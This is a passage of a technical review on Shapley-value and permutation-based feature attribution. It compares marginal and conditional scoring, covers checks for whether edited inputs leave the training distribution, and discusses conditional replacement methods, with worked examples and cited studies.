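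In another experiment, Frye and colleagues knew the right explanation in advance. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite number. An outlier detector identified these unusual points with 100% accuracy. They are unusual because their first five features disagree with the others, so an explanation was counted as wrong unless those five had the highest scores. Marginal scoring was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional scoring had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

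Marginal scoring fails here because it creates outliers. Combining some features from an ordinary point near 0 with others from an ordinary point near 1 gives an outlier. This failure is strong evidence against marginal scoring for models whose task is to detect broken correlations. The test also favours conditional scoring, because Frye and colleagues defined the distribution themselves and could sample from it exactly.

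Their third result is that if a model predicts the true probability of each outcome, v(S) equals the probability of the outcome given the known features, and so no longer depends on the model. They checked this on survey data, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. This supports using conditional scores to identify which features carry information about LSD use, although by the same argument any sufficiently accurate model would get the same scores.

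With many features, the conditional distributions have to be estimated. Frye and colleagues offer two methods: training a network to generate plausible values for the missing features, or training one to predict the output of the model being explained from incomplete inputs. The second method was more accurate on all four datasets. On the drug data, where they could compute the lowest possible squared error (0.0436), the second method had an error of 0.0441 and marginal scoring had an error of 0.0634. This comparison tests how well each method approximates the conditional rule, so it gives no independent reason to prefer that rule.

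In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) warn that, in the second method, a network flexible enough to fit its training examples perfectly would reproduce the estimates taken directly from the dataset, including the equal credits that Sundararajan and Najmi described. Choosing the network's settings by its error on held-out data, as Frye and colleagues did, makes this less likely, but the result then depends on how well the network generalises.

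### Whether the purpose can decide

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that neither marginal nor conditional scoring is right in general. Marginal scoring is "true to the model" and conditional scoring is "true to the data", so the choice should depend on whether someone wants to understand the model or the data.

To illustrate explaining the model's function, the paper uses a model that predicts whether borrowers on the lending site LendingClub will default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by their Shapley values and replaced as many as ten of them, in that order, with their averages. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. Conditional scoring sometimes gives a high rank to features that the model ignores, and changing those features doesn't affect an applicant's predicted risk. The result follows almost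 directly from the formula, as in the linear tests by Janzing and colleagues, because a feature's marginal credit in this model is the change in the log odds of default when the feature moves to its average.

The other example uses gene activity in patients with leukaemia. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then tried to find those genes by fitting a Lasso model and ranking its features. Lasso is a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scoring recovered more of the true genes because it spreads credit to the ones that Lasso left out. Requiring zero credit for unused features would be a mistake here, because which gene Lasso picks is partly an accident.

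However, they got a similar improvement from marginal scoring by replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, a type of regression that itself spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours. A scientist who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the scoring method.

Kumar and colleagues doubt that either rule makes the Shapley value a good explanation, and call the choice between them a "catch-22". Marginal scoring depends on outputs that have little to do with what the model learned. Conditional scoring requires someone to decide which columns count as separate features, and that decision can change the results even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

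Suppose A and B are independent features that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model returns A × B. When both are 1, each gets a credit of 1/2. Now add a column C that is an exact copy of B. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, the conditional credit for A rises to 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The information in B loses a third of its credit because it appears twice. They note that if B is a sensitive feature and C a harmless-looking copy, two fairness audits of the same function could give different numbers.

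They also argue that Shapley values don't give people what they want from explanations, whichever rule an analyst uses. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later raised a related objection. Both call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. The first paper shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. The second proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in boolean functions with any number of variables. Shapley values are therefore not a reliable way to identify which facts were enough to secure a decision.

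### Keeping the intervention but discounting unreal inputs

Some researchers have tried to combine the two rules. Yeh and colleagues keep the chosen reference input x′ of Baseline Shapley but multiply each output by the probability density p of the input that produced it:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest)

An impossible input has zero density and so contributes nothing. Joint Baseline Shapley uses this value function v, which is provably the only one that meets a list of conditions, including one on robustness. If the difference between two models, multiplied by the density, is at most ε everywhere, their scores differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε. Altering a model only where data are very rare therefore changes the scores only slightly. Conditional scoring has no such guarantee because it divides by the probability of the known values, which can be tiny.

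To test this, Yeh and colleagues built a census income model that was biased by sex, then retrained it to have the opposite bias on unreal inputs. The two models agreed on more than 99% of the test records. The marginal score for sex became negative, and the estimated conditional scores fell by more than half, while the Joint Baseline score hardly changed. Frye and colleagues had found conditional scores to be stable in a similar test. Exact conditional scores would not change if a model changed only on impossible inputs, so the way the scores were estimated may explain part of the difference. In one version, Yeh and colleagues attacked the second network that estimates the scores. In the other, they limited the estimated densities for numerical stability, so unreal inputs still had some weight.

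The drawback of this guarantee is that the scores explain f × p rather than f. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example where this goes badly wrong. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal variables, and let the model be f = exp(x1²/2). The density p contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), which cancels the model exactly, so f × p depends only on x2. In the version of the method that averages over many reference inputs, x1 gets no credit for any input, although it is the only feature the model uses.

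Predictions for unusual applicants are also difficult to explain. The credits add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), and if x is rare enough, the first term is close to zero whatever the model predicts, so two unusual applicants with very different predictions would have almost the same total to explain.

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which leaves the output alone and restricts the inputs. The analyst chooses a region Z where the model's behaviour matters, draws the missing features as in marginal scoring, throws away any combination outside Z, and averages the rest:

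v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | (x_S, X_rest) is in Z ]

The model's behaviour outside Z cannot affect the scores. But the analyst has to choose Z, train a classifier to recognise it, and make sure that random draws have a nonzero probability of landing in it. The exact two-copy data fail the last condition, because a random x2 almost never equals x1.

We can get round this by letting Z be a narrow band in which x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.05. For t = 0.9, fixing x1 leaves x2 spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95. The average output is 0.9, as it is when x2 is fixed instead, so each feature gets a credit of 0.2 for every k. ManifoldShap therefore gives the conditional answer, and for k = 0 it credits a feature that the model doesn't use. At t = 0.97, however, the band runs into the edge of the data and k does affect the credit for x1, which becomes 0.24 + 0.01k.

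A wider band would make the scores more like marginal ones and more dependent on k. No rule can avoid this conflict entirely. The models with k = 0 and k = −1 agree on all the data, but the first ignores x2 and the second ignores x1. A distributionally faithful measure must give both models the same scores. If it also gives every unused feature zero, both features must get zero in both models, and the scores no longer add up to t − 1/2.

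### Adding a causal graph

Both rules also ignore how the features affect one another in the world. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, consider a case where X1 influences the output both directly and through X2. Marginal scoring leaves out the indirect effect because it draws X2 as if X1 had no effect on it. Conditional scoring includes the indirect effect, but it also credits X2 with an effect it did not cause, because learning X2 changes the expected value of X1.

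Some earlier asymmetric causal methods require causes to enter the calculation before their effects. Sun and colleagues object that this rule never credits a cause for its interactions with its effects. The symmetric causal Shapley value drops the rule, but they object that it can set an effect X2 to its observed value without setting its cause X1 to the value that helped produce it. Their method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of to the features, so it can separate the direct influence of X1 from the part that passes through X2. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that feature importance needs causal context.

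These methods require a causal graph, which an analyst often doesn't have. Janzing and colleagues don't need one because they study only what the model does with the numbers it receives. A graph helps when the question is how a real change, such as a rise in someone's income, would affect her other features and, through them, the prediction. But using a graph does not by itself keep inputs on the distribution. If the model receives one value of X1 while X2 is generated from a different value of X1, the inputs can be a pair that never occurs together.

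### An audit with fraud analysts

Most of this debate relies on axioms and on experiments without human users. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value in a study with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets. In each review, they saw a model's score, decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence. Most reviews also included an explanation, and participants said whether it was clear or confusing. The reviews without an explanation served as a control. The screen looked the same for every kind of Shapley value.

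Analysts found explanations clearest when they came from the version of marginal scoring that draws each missing feature separately, as QII does, and so breaks all the correlations between features. The odds that an analyst called these explanations clear were 1.52 times the average for all explanations. Other methods that ignore the data distribution did badly, so this result does not show that people prefer unreal inputs. Replacing missing features with zeros gave an odds ratio of 0.57, and drawing them uniformly from a fixed range gave 0.79. Conditional scoring gave 1.23, which was not significantly different from average.

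No kind of explanation made the analysts' decisions significantly more accurate. Conditional scoring raised their confidence, though, with an odds ratio of 1.58 compared with no explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions.

The study provides little evidence about how well conditional scoring works when its Shapley values are computed accurately. To keep explanations fast, the researchers trained networks to approximate each kind of Shapley value. These networks found the most important feature 63% of the time for conditional scoring, compared with 82% for the version the analysts found clearest. The ratings also can't show which explanations were correct, because an analyst can find a wrong explanation clear.

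### Matching the rule to the purpose

For debugging, marginal scoring is usually the better choice. Suppose a developer suspects that a medical model uses the patient's record number. An unused feature always has a marginal score of zero, so a score that differs from zero by more than sampling error shows that the number affects the output. A conditional score cannot show this. The size of the marginal score is less reliable evidence, because when features are correlated it may depend mostly on outputs that training did not determine. A marginal score of zero also doesn't prove that a feature is unused. In the two-copy example, both marginal scores are zero at t = 0.5 for every k.

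Unusual inputs matter in themselves in stress testing. Suppose x1 and x2 are sensors that normally agree, but the second fails and the model receives (0.9, 0.1). The model f_0 still returns 0.9, but f_3 returns 3.3. Conditional scoring would hide this danger because it gives the two models identical scores. An engineer's distribution of interest should include such failures, and she will learn more by running the model on the failures she expects than by averaging over random combinations.

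Conditional scoring is more suitable for describing a model in ordinary use, such as finding which facts about borrowers go with a high predicted risk, provided that the estimates are good. But it is a poor guide for a borrower who wants to lower her predicted risk, because she may improve a feature with a high conditional score and find that the prediction stays the same. Marginal scoring or Baseline Shapley is better for this purpose, as long as the scores are based on changes she could make.

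An audit for discrimination may need both rules. The marginal score for gender shows whether the model uses the gender column, but the census experiments found that a developer can reduce that score to zero and leave nearly all the decisions unchanged. The conditional score detects dependence through other columns, but it doesn't distinguish a stand-in for gender from a legitimate requirement that happens to correlate with it. The moving company's classifier could get a high conditional score for gender even if it used only lifting strength. The auditor would still have to find out which columns account for the dependence and whether the job requires heavy lifting.

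## Checking whether the edited inputs have left the training distribution

Marginal scoring may suit a debugging task or an audit, but its results are easier to interpret if the analyst knows how many of the edited inputs resemble real ones. She can check this in several ways, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

One example can illustrate most of these checks. Let x1 and x2 be standard normal features with correlation 0.9. The analyst permutes the values of x1 across the rows, which makes them independent of x2.

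### Rules that exclude impossible combinations

The easiest check is a list of rules that every real record must satisfy. In two examples from Mase and colleagues, a person without children cannot have a male first child, and a patient's minimum oxygen level cannot be above that patient's average. A short program can count how many edited records break a rule. It helps to run the program on the real records first, because if one of them breaks a rule, either the rule is wrong or the record contains an error.

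*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) checked edited US census records against rules about which values are possible. The records had five numerical features. Age, capital gains and capital losses could not be negative, and weekly working hours had to lie between 0 and 168. Burger edited the records by adding random noise. Independent noise broke at least one rule in 72.86% of the records, and noise that preserved the correlations between features did so in 73.20%. Most people report no capital gains or losses, and symmetric noise turns a zero into a negative number half the time. With two such columns, about three-quarters of the records will break a rule, whether or not the noise preserves the correlations.

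Burger distinguishes physical limits from limits created by how a dataset was selected or recorded. A person can be 15 or 38.4 years old, but neither age appears in this census dataset. The age 38.4 is missing because the census records whole years. The model was trained on neither age, so both matter for extrapolation.

Permutation only reuses values that already occur in a column, so it can never break a rule about a single column. Only rules about combinations of values can detect the unrealistic rows it creates, and someone has to think of those rules. Many unrealistic combinations break no rule, such as Mase and colleagues' example of a defendant with the lowest age in the data and the highest number of prior arrests. In the correlated-normal example, no pair of values is impossible, so checking rules finds no violations.

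### Distance and density

To find improbable combinations, the analyst can measure how far the edited points lie from the real ones. In the example, the obvious thing to look at is the gap x1 − x2. Its variance is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

real points: 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the standard deviation is 0.447

permuted points: 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the standard deviation is 1.414

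In the original data, three standard deviations of the gap is 1.34. If the gap is normally distributed, only about 0.3% of real points have a gap larger than this. For the permuted points, 1.34 is 0.949 standard deviations, so about 34% of them exceed it.

The Mahalanobis distance generalises this calculation to any number of features. It measures how far a point is from the mean, counting a step as longer if it goes in a direction in which the data vary little. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, its square is

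D² = (x1² − 2ρ·x1·x2 + x2²) / (1 − ρ²)

Permuting doesn't change the averages of x1² and x2², which are both 1. It does change the average of x1·x2, from 0.9 to 0. The mean of D² is therefore

real points: (1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 1) / 0.19 = 2

permuted points: (1 − 0 + 1) / 0.19 ≈ 10.5

Single points can be much more extreme. Neither 1.5 nor −1 is an unusual value, but the pair (1.5, −1) has a D² of 31.3, and only about one real point in six million lies that far out. The pair (1.27, 1.27) is just as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its D² is only 1.7.

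The Mahalanobis distance uses only means, variances and correlations, so it can miss other kinds of dependence. Suppose the real points lie on a circle of radius 1, with x1 = sin θ and x2 = cos θ for a random angle θ. The features are uncorrelated, and D² is 2 for every real point. Permuting one feature moves nearly every point off the circle, but the mean of D² is still 2. The centre of the circle, which can never occur, has a D² of 0 and so appears to be the most typical point.

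Distance to the nearest real examples avoids this mistake, but the analyst must decide what counts as far. Burger divides the real data into three parts, measures the distance from each point in the second part to its ten nearest neighbours in the first, and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of those distances. About 10% of new real points should exceed this threshold, so a share well above 10% among the edited points suggests that they have left the training distribution.

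Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, adapted the idea to random forests. They measure how far a permuted point is from the training examples in its own leaves, the groups into which the trees sort inputs, since only these examples determine the prediction. Even a harmless permutation moves points a little, so before training they add a column of random numbers independent of the rest of the data. They then test whether permuting a real feature produces larger distances than permuting the random column.

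In simulations with eight features, the nearest-neighbour test gave p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 for two correlated features, while the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. It also detected the dependence between the two coordinates of a circle. But it became unreliable when there were many features. With 50 to 150 examples and up to 250 features, the distances for dependent and independent features became similar, and none of the distance formulas tried prevented this. The proposed remedy is to combine correlated features into a few summary features before running the test. For data with thousands of gene measurements, a nearest-neighbour test that finds nothing is therefore not reassuring.

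### Training a classifier to tell real inputs from edited ones

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish the edited records from the real ones. The analyst labels the real records 0 and the edited ones 1, trains the classifier on part of the data, and tests it on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means that the classifier does no better than chance. In the correlated-normal example, the best possible classifier is right only about 76% of the time, because many permuted points land where real points are common.

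The analyst doesn't have to choose a distance, and the classifier can pick up patterns she hasn't thought of. She can also see which records it identifies most confidently. With equal numbers of real and edited records, if the classifier gives a record the correct probability η of being edited, then η/(1 − η) is the density of edited records at that point divided by the density of real ones. At (1.5, −1) this ratio is more than 500,000.

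Accuracy near 50% could mean that the edited inputs match the training distribution, or that the classifier is too weak to detect the difference. Logistic regression on x1 and x2 would learn nothing here, because the permutation leaves each column's distribution unchanged. Adding the product x1·x2 as a third input lets it detect the permutation. High accuracy is more conclusive, provided that the analyst measures it on held-out records. The same approach can be used for text with some words masked. For activations inside a network, researchers also use measures of divergence between distributions.

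### Overlap in causal inference

Statisticians already use such a classifier to estimate the effects of real treatments. In a randomised trial, treatment is independent of patients' other characteristics. Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019), in *Permutation Weighting*, imitate a trial by shuffling the treatment column of ordinary observational data, which is the same edit as a feature permutation. They don't need to know what would have happened to the shuffled patients. Instead, they train a classifier to distinguish shuffled records from real ones and give each real record the weight

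w(a, x) = p(a)·p(x) / p(a, x)

where a is the treatment and x stands for the patient's other characteristics. This is the density ratio η/(1 − η) again. A weighted average over the real records then estimates the average over the shuffled ones.

The method requires positivity, also called overlap, which means that p(a | x) is above zero for every treatment a and every kind of patient x. If doctors never give a drug to pregnant women, we cannot estimate its effect on them, however we weight the records. Permuting a feature similarly requires that every value of that feature can occur with every combination of the other features' values. The two-copy data violate this condition completely because x2 determines x1.

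The correlated normals satisfy positivity, since a normal density is never exactly zero, but this helps little. The weights have infinite variance for any correlation of 0.5 or more, so a weighted average would depend mostly on a few rare records. The real data therefore contain very little information about the region where the permutation places many of its points.

Political scientists face the same difficulty when they ask what would happen if a country changed its form of government. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove that if two models agree near the centre of the data and their slopes are at most L1 and L2, they can differ by up to about (L1 + L2)d at a distance d from that centre. Their bound resembles the slope bound for functions that agree on the support. Because it is an upper limit, a large distance means that two models could disagree but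 does not show that they do.

King and Zeng measure distance by taking the difference between two records on each variable, dividing it by that variable's range, and averaging over the variables. As a rule of thumb, they count the records whose distance from the counterfactual is less than the typical distance between two records, about 0.1 in their data. They also check whether the counterfactual lies inside the convex hull of the data. They applied both checks to a dataset that political scientists had used to predict state collapse. Each record in it describes one country in one year.

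| Change to the form of government | Records edited | Inside the convex hull | Average share of the data within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% |
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% |

Each edit changes a single input, and the results depend heavily on the record and the direction of the change. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 is inside the hull, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 is outside it, since no autocracy in the data resembled Canada in other respects. King and Zeng add the distance measure because the hull can contain empty regions. Their dataset had only a handful of variables. With hundreds of features, nearly every new record would be outside the hull, as Balestriero and colleagues found for images, so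 the hull check would no longer distinguish edited records from real ones.

### Whether leaving the distribution changes the conclusion

These checks don't use the output of the model under study, except for the leaf distances, which use the structure of a forest. They can show that an edited input is off-distribution, but the influence score may still be sound. Suppose the true answer in the correlated-normal example is x1 and the model has learned exactly this. Its output is then correct at every permuted point, including (1.5, −1).

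A less accurate model could be badly wrong at the same points, and those errors would matter because the 34% of permuted points with a gap above 1.34 contribute about 78% of the mean squared change in the output x1. Their share is large because the edits that move furthest from the data also tend to change the feature most. The analyst could leave these points out and see whether the score changes, but she would then be measuring the effect of smaller edits, which is a different quantity. King and Zeng similarly warn that after dropping the cases that lack overlap, the remaining cases describe a different population.

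Training the same kind of model several times with different random seeds gives more direct evidence. The analyst compares how much the models' predictions vary on real inputs and on edited ones. If the models agree on the real inputs but not on the edited ones, the influence score depends on predictions that the training data did not determine. Hooker and Mentch saw this pattern in 100 small neural networks. The target was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The standard deviation across the networks' predictions grew sharply away from the diagonal where the data lay.

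Random forests trained on the same kind of data made a different error. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, some trees predicted from training examples at the low end of the diagonal and others from examples at the high end. The forest's average prediction therefore depended on x2 as well as x1, so x2 appeared important when it was permuted. Hooker and Mentch found this bias in the average of 100 forests, so averaging more forests would not remove it.

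Agreement between retrained models is weak evidence that their predictions are right. A linear model fitted to the two-copy data from starting weights of zero ends at k = −0.5 whatever the seed. The drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues observed could also make networks agree on very unusual inputs even if none of them has learned what to predict there. Comparing different kinds of model, such as a forest, a network and a linear regression, is a stronger test. But it covers only the models that someone chose to try, and King and Zeng point out that researchers usually try the convenient ones.

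### Rankings that flip between retrainings

Retraining can also change which feature appears most important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how common this is in 77 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They ranked each model's features by average absolute Shapley value and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more.

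By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest, partly because a dataset with more features has more pairs that could flip. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% an underestimate, since a check with 20 models will often miss a pair that flips only slightly more than 10% of the time. However, they put the chance of detecting such a pair at 60% in one passage and 32% in another, so the size of the underestimate is unclear. They also note that the datasets come mainly from a benchmark collection and may not represent the data companies use.

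Correlation alone is not enough to make two features swap places in an importance ranking. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one feature was clearly more important. Lending Club loan data had three correlated pairs, and none of them swapped.

It would be easy to read the survey as a measure of how often influence scores depend on extrapolation, but rankings can flip without any edited inputs. Caraker and colleagues show this with a linear model that has two features with equal true coefficients. If the noise in the answers has variance σ² and there are n training examples, the variance of the difference between the two estimated coefficients is at least

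2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

At a correlation of 0.9, this is ten times as large as for independent features. Chance determines which coefficient comes out larger, and anyone can read the ranking from the fitted formula without running the model on any made-up records. The survey's scores came from TreeSHAP, a method for tree models that, according to Mase and colleagues, uses only observed values.

On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues also ranked features by permutation importance, which uses edited inputs. With this method, 91% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 41% for TreeSHAP. They attribute the difference to the greater variability of permutation scores. Extrapolation may also have contributed, but the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

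Stable rankings don't rule out extrapolation either. When Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 retrained models gave identical rankings. But the features were still just as correlated, so permuting one of them would have produced just as many unrealistic inputs.

A flipped ranking shows that the training procedure does not determine how credit is divided between two features, which is a good reason not to tell a rejected applicant that one of them was decisive. It also identifies correlated features, whose edited values are the most likely to need checking. To find out whether extrapolation is involved, the analyst has to check whether the models' individual predictions disagree more on the edited inputs than on the real ones.

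## Choosing replacement values for tabular data

If the edited records lie far from the real ones, the analyst can draw replacement values from a different source. The most common tools draw them from anywhere in the feature's own column.

### Permutation importance, partial dependence and ICE

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 as part of the random forest method. The analyst measures the model's average loss on a dataset, shuffles one column, and measures the loss again. For N records, the importance of feature j is

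VI_j = (1/N) Σ [ L(y_i, f(x_i with feature j shuffled)) − L(y_i, f(x_i)) ]

where L(y, f) is the loss when the model outputs f and the correct answer is y. Shuffling is a form of marginal replacement, as in QII, but this score also needs the correct answers, because it measures lost accuracy.

Jerome Friedman proposed partial dependence plots in the same year. They show whether the output rises or falls with a feature, which a single score cannot do. The analyst sets feature j to the same value v in every record, averages the outputs, and repeats this for a range of values:

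PD_j(v) = (1/N) Σ f(x_i with feature j set to v)

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws a separate line for each record:

ICE_{i,j}(v) = f(x_i with feature j set to v)

The partial dependence curve is the average of the individual conditional expectation (ICE) lines. If a higher dose raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it for the rest, the curve can be flat while the ICE lines cross.

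In the two-copy example, shuffling x1 replaces it with an independent value x1′. The model then outputs (1 + k)x1′ − kt. The correct answer is t, so the error is (1 + k)(x1′ − t). The mean of (x1′ − t)² for two independent uniform numbers is 1/6, and the same steps work for x2. Permutation therefore raises the mean squared error by

(1 + k)²/6 for x1 and k²/6 for x2

For k = 9 these scores are 16.7 and 13.5. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of only 0.083. The partial dependence curves have slopes of 1 + k and −k, so for k = 9 the curve for x1 runs from −4.5 to 5.5, although every real output lies between 0 and 1. Each ICE line passes through the data at a single point, where v = t.

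The scores can also be low. When k = −0.5, the model averages the two copies and each feature scores 1/24, a quarter of what x1 scores when the model uses it alone. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) describes this masking in forests. After one feature is shuffled, its correlated partners still carry most of the information, so accuracy hardly falls. The paper proposes removing the partners before calculating the score.

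### A simulation with known coefficients

On real data nobody knows the correct importance scores. Hooker and Mentch therefore generated data from a formula:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The features are independent except for x1 and x2, which are linked by a Gaussian copula. These two start as normally distributed numbers with a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and each is then transformed separately to make it uniform.

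For each setting, Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 records and trained a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear regression. They ranked the ten features by permutation importance, from 1 (least important) to 10 (most important), and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations (50 according to their text, 10 according to a figure caption). The first five features have the same coefficient, so each should have an average rank of 6.

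With independent features, all three kinds of model gave the correct order, including the ties. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear model's ranking did not change.

In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, tried seven correlations from 0 to 0.9, and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, any correlation made the pair look more important than x3, x4 and x5. Larger samples eliminated this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In the strong case, the pair's average rank never fell below 5, although the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

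The plots also became less reliable. At a correlation of 0.9, the networks' ICE lines for x1 were far from the true straight line even after averaging over 50 simulations, and a single network's lines would vary more.

### Why forests and networks inflate the pair

A regression tree predicts the average answer of the training examples in the leaf where an input lands:

f(x) = Σ w_i y_i, where w_i = 1/|L(x)| if example i is in the leaf L(x), and 0 otherwise

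The potential nearest neighbours of x are the training examples that could share a leaf with it. A leaf is a rectangle that contains at least a few training examples. Where data are plentiful, a small rectangle is enough, so the potential neighbours all lie close to x. If there are no data near x, the rectangle must be larger to include enough examples, so the potential neighbours are farther away.

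This is why the forests described earlier assigned importance to x2, an irrelevant feature correlated with x1, the correct answer. Shuffling x2 might move a record from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), where there are no training examples nearby. In one tree, the leaf containing the new point may extend upwards to examples near (0.9, 0.9), giving the correct prediction of about 0.9. In another, it may extend sideways to examples near (0.1, 0.1), giving a prediction of about 0.1. If a quarter of the trees predict 0.1 and the rest predict 0.9, the forest predicts 0.7, so shuffling an irrelevant feature has changed the output by 0.2. In Hooker and Mentch's plotted example, nearly every training point was a potential neighbour of the permuted one.

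This doesn't fully explain why both x1 and x2 rose in the ten-feature simulation, where they matter equally. Hooker and Mentch add that the two features together produce a strong signal along the diagonal, so the trees split on them more often. More splits reduce a forest's usual tendency to flatten its predictions near the ends of a feature's range.

Correlated features can score high because of extrapolation, but also because correlation affects which features a forest uses. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated twelve features, the first four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. The fourth had a coefficient of zero, but trees often chose it for their first split because it could stand in for the first two. The effect was strongest when each split could choose from only a small random subset of the features. Part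 of a correlated feature's high score therefore reflects the forest's real dependence on it, even if the feature has no effect in the formula that generated the data.

Neural networks' predictions vary widely between training runs in regions with no training data. Squared error rises whether a prediction is too high or too low, so this variation makes the replaced features look important.

For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected permutation importance, averaged over records, is

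2β_j² × (variance of feature j)

where β_j is the fitted coefficient. The correlations between features do not appear in it. The model still extrapolates to the empty corners, but its predictions there are good because the true function really is linear and the data determine the coefficients well. With 2,000 records and so little noise, the estimated coefficients of x1 and x2 typically differ by only about 0.03. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, make the general point that extrapolation is "straightforward in parametric models" and becomes hard when the form of the function is unknown. The protection comes from knowing the right form, and it fails if the features are exact copies, since every f_k is linear.

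### Drawing values that fit the other features

The most direct remedy is conditional replacement. In the correlated-normal example, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, a record with x2 = −1 would get a new x1 from a normal distribution with mean −0.9 and standard deviation 0.44. The pair (1.5, −1), which ordinary shuffling easily produces, would require an x1 value 5.5 standard deviations above that mean.

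Strobl and colleagues argued for conditional replacement for a different reason. Ordinary shuffling breaks a feature's links with both the answer and the other features. Losing either can lower accuracy, but usually only the link with the answer is of interest. In their example, hospitals where more patients suffer complications after surgery also have more deaths. The correlation disappears among equally ill patients, so someone who already knows how ill the patients are learns little about mortality from the complication rate.

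Their procedure shuffles values only among similar records. For each tree in the forest, the analyst

1. measures the tree's accuracy on records that it did not see in training;
2. takes every threshold at which the tree splits one of the features correlated with feature j, and uses these thresholds to divide the whole input space into a grid;
3. shuffles feature j within each cell of the grid and measures the accuracy again;
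4. records the drop in accuracy, and averages it over all the trees.

In the twelve-feature simulation, features 1 and 2 had coefficients of 5, and features 5 and 6, which were independent of the rest, had coefficients of −5. Ordinary shuffling greatly overrated the correlated features. With conditional shuffling, features 1, 2, 5 and 6 got nearly equal scores, but the correlated features with small or zero coefficients still scored somewhat too high.

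That near-equality suggests that the grid was coarse. Given the other three correlated features, feature 1 retains only 13% of its variance, so exact conditional replacement should have given it a much lower score than feature 5. The shuffled values probably still moved a long way within each cell. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, note that when conditioning on many features, the cells have to be large enough to contain several records, and some extrapolation remains.

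Another approach is to shuffle residuals. The analyst trains a second model to predict feature j from the other features and calculates each record's residual, the real value minus the predicted one. She then shuffles the residuals and adds them back to the predictions. This works well if the size of the residuals doesn't depend on the other features. But Borgonovo and colleagues show that it can produce impossible values. Suppose two features, each uniform on [0, 1], follow a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.95, and a record has x2 = 0.95. The second model predicts x1 at about 0.93, and adding a typical residual of 0.09 gives 1.02, which is outside the range of the data.

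Borgonovo and colleagues' solution is to shuffle the residuals on a different scale:

1. Replace each value in a column with the standard normal number of the same rank, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. Do this for every column.
2. Predict the transformed feature j from the other transformed features, using a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions.
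4. Convert each result back to the original value of the same rank.

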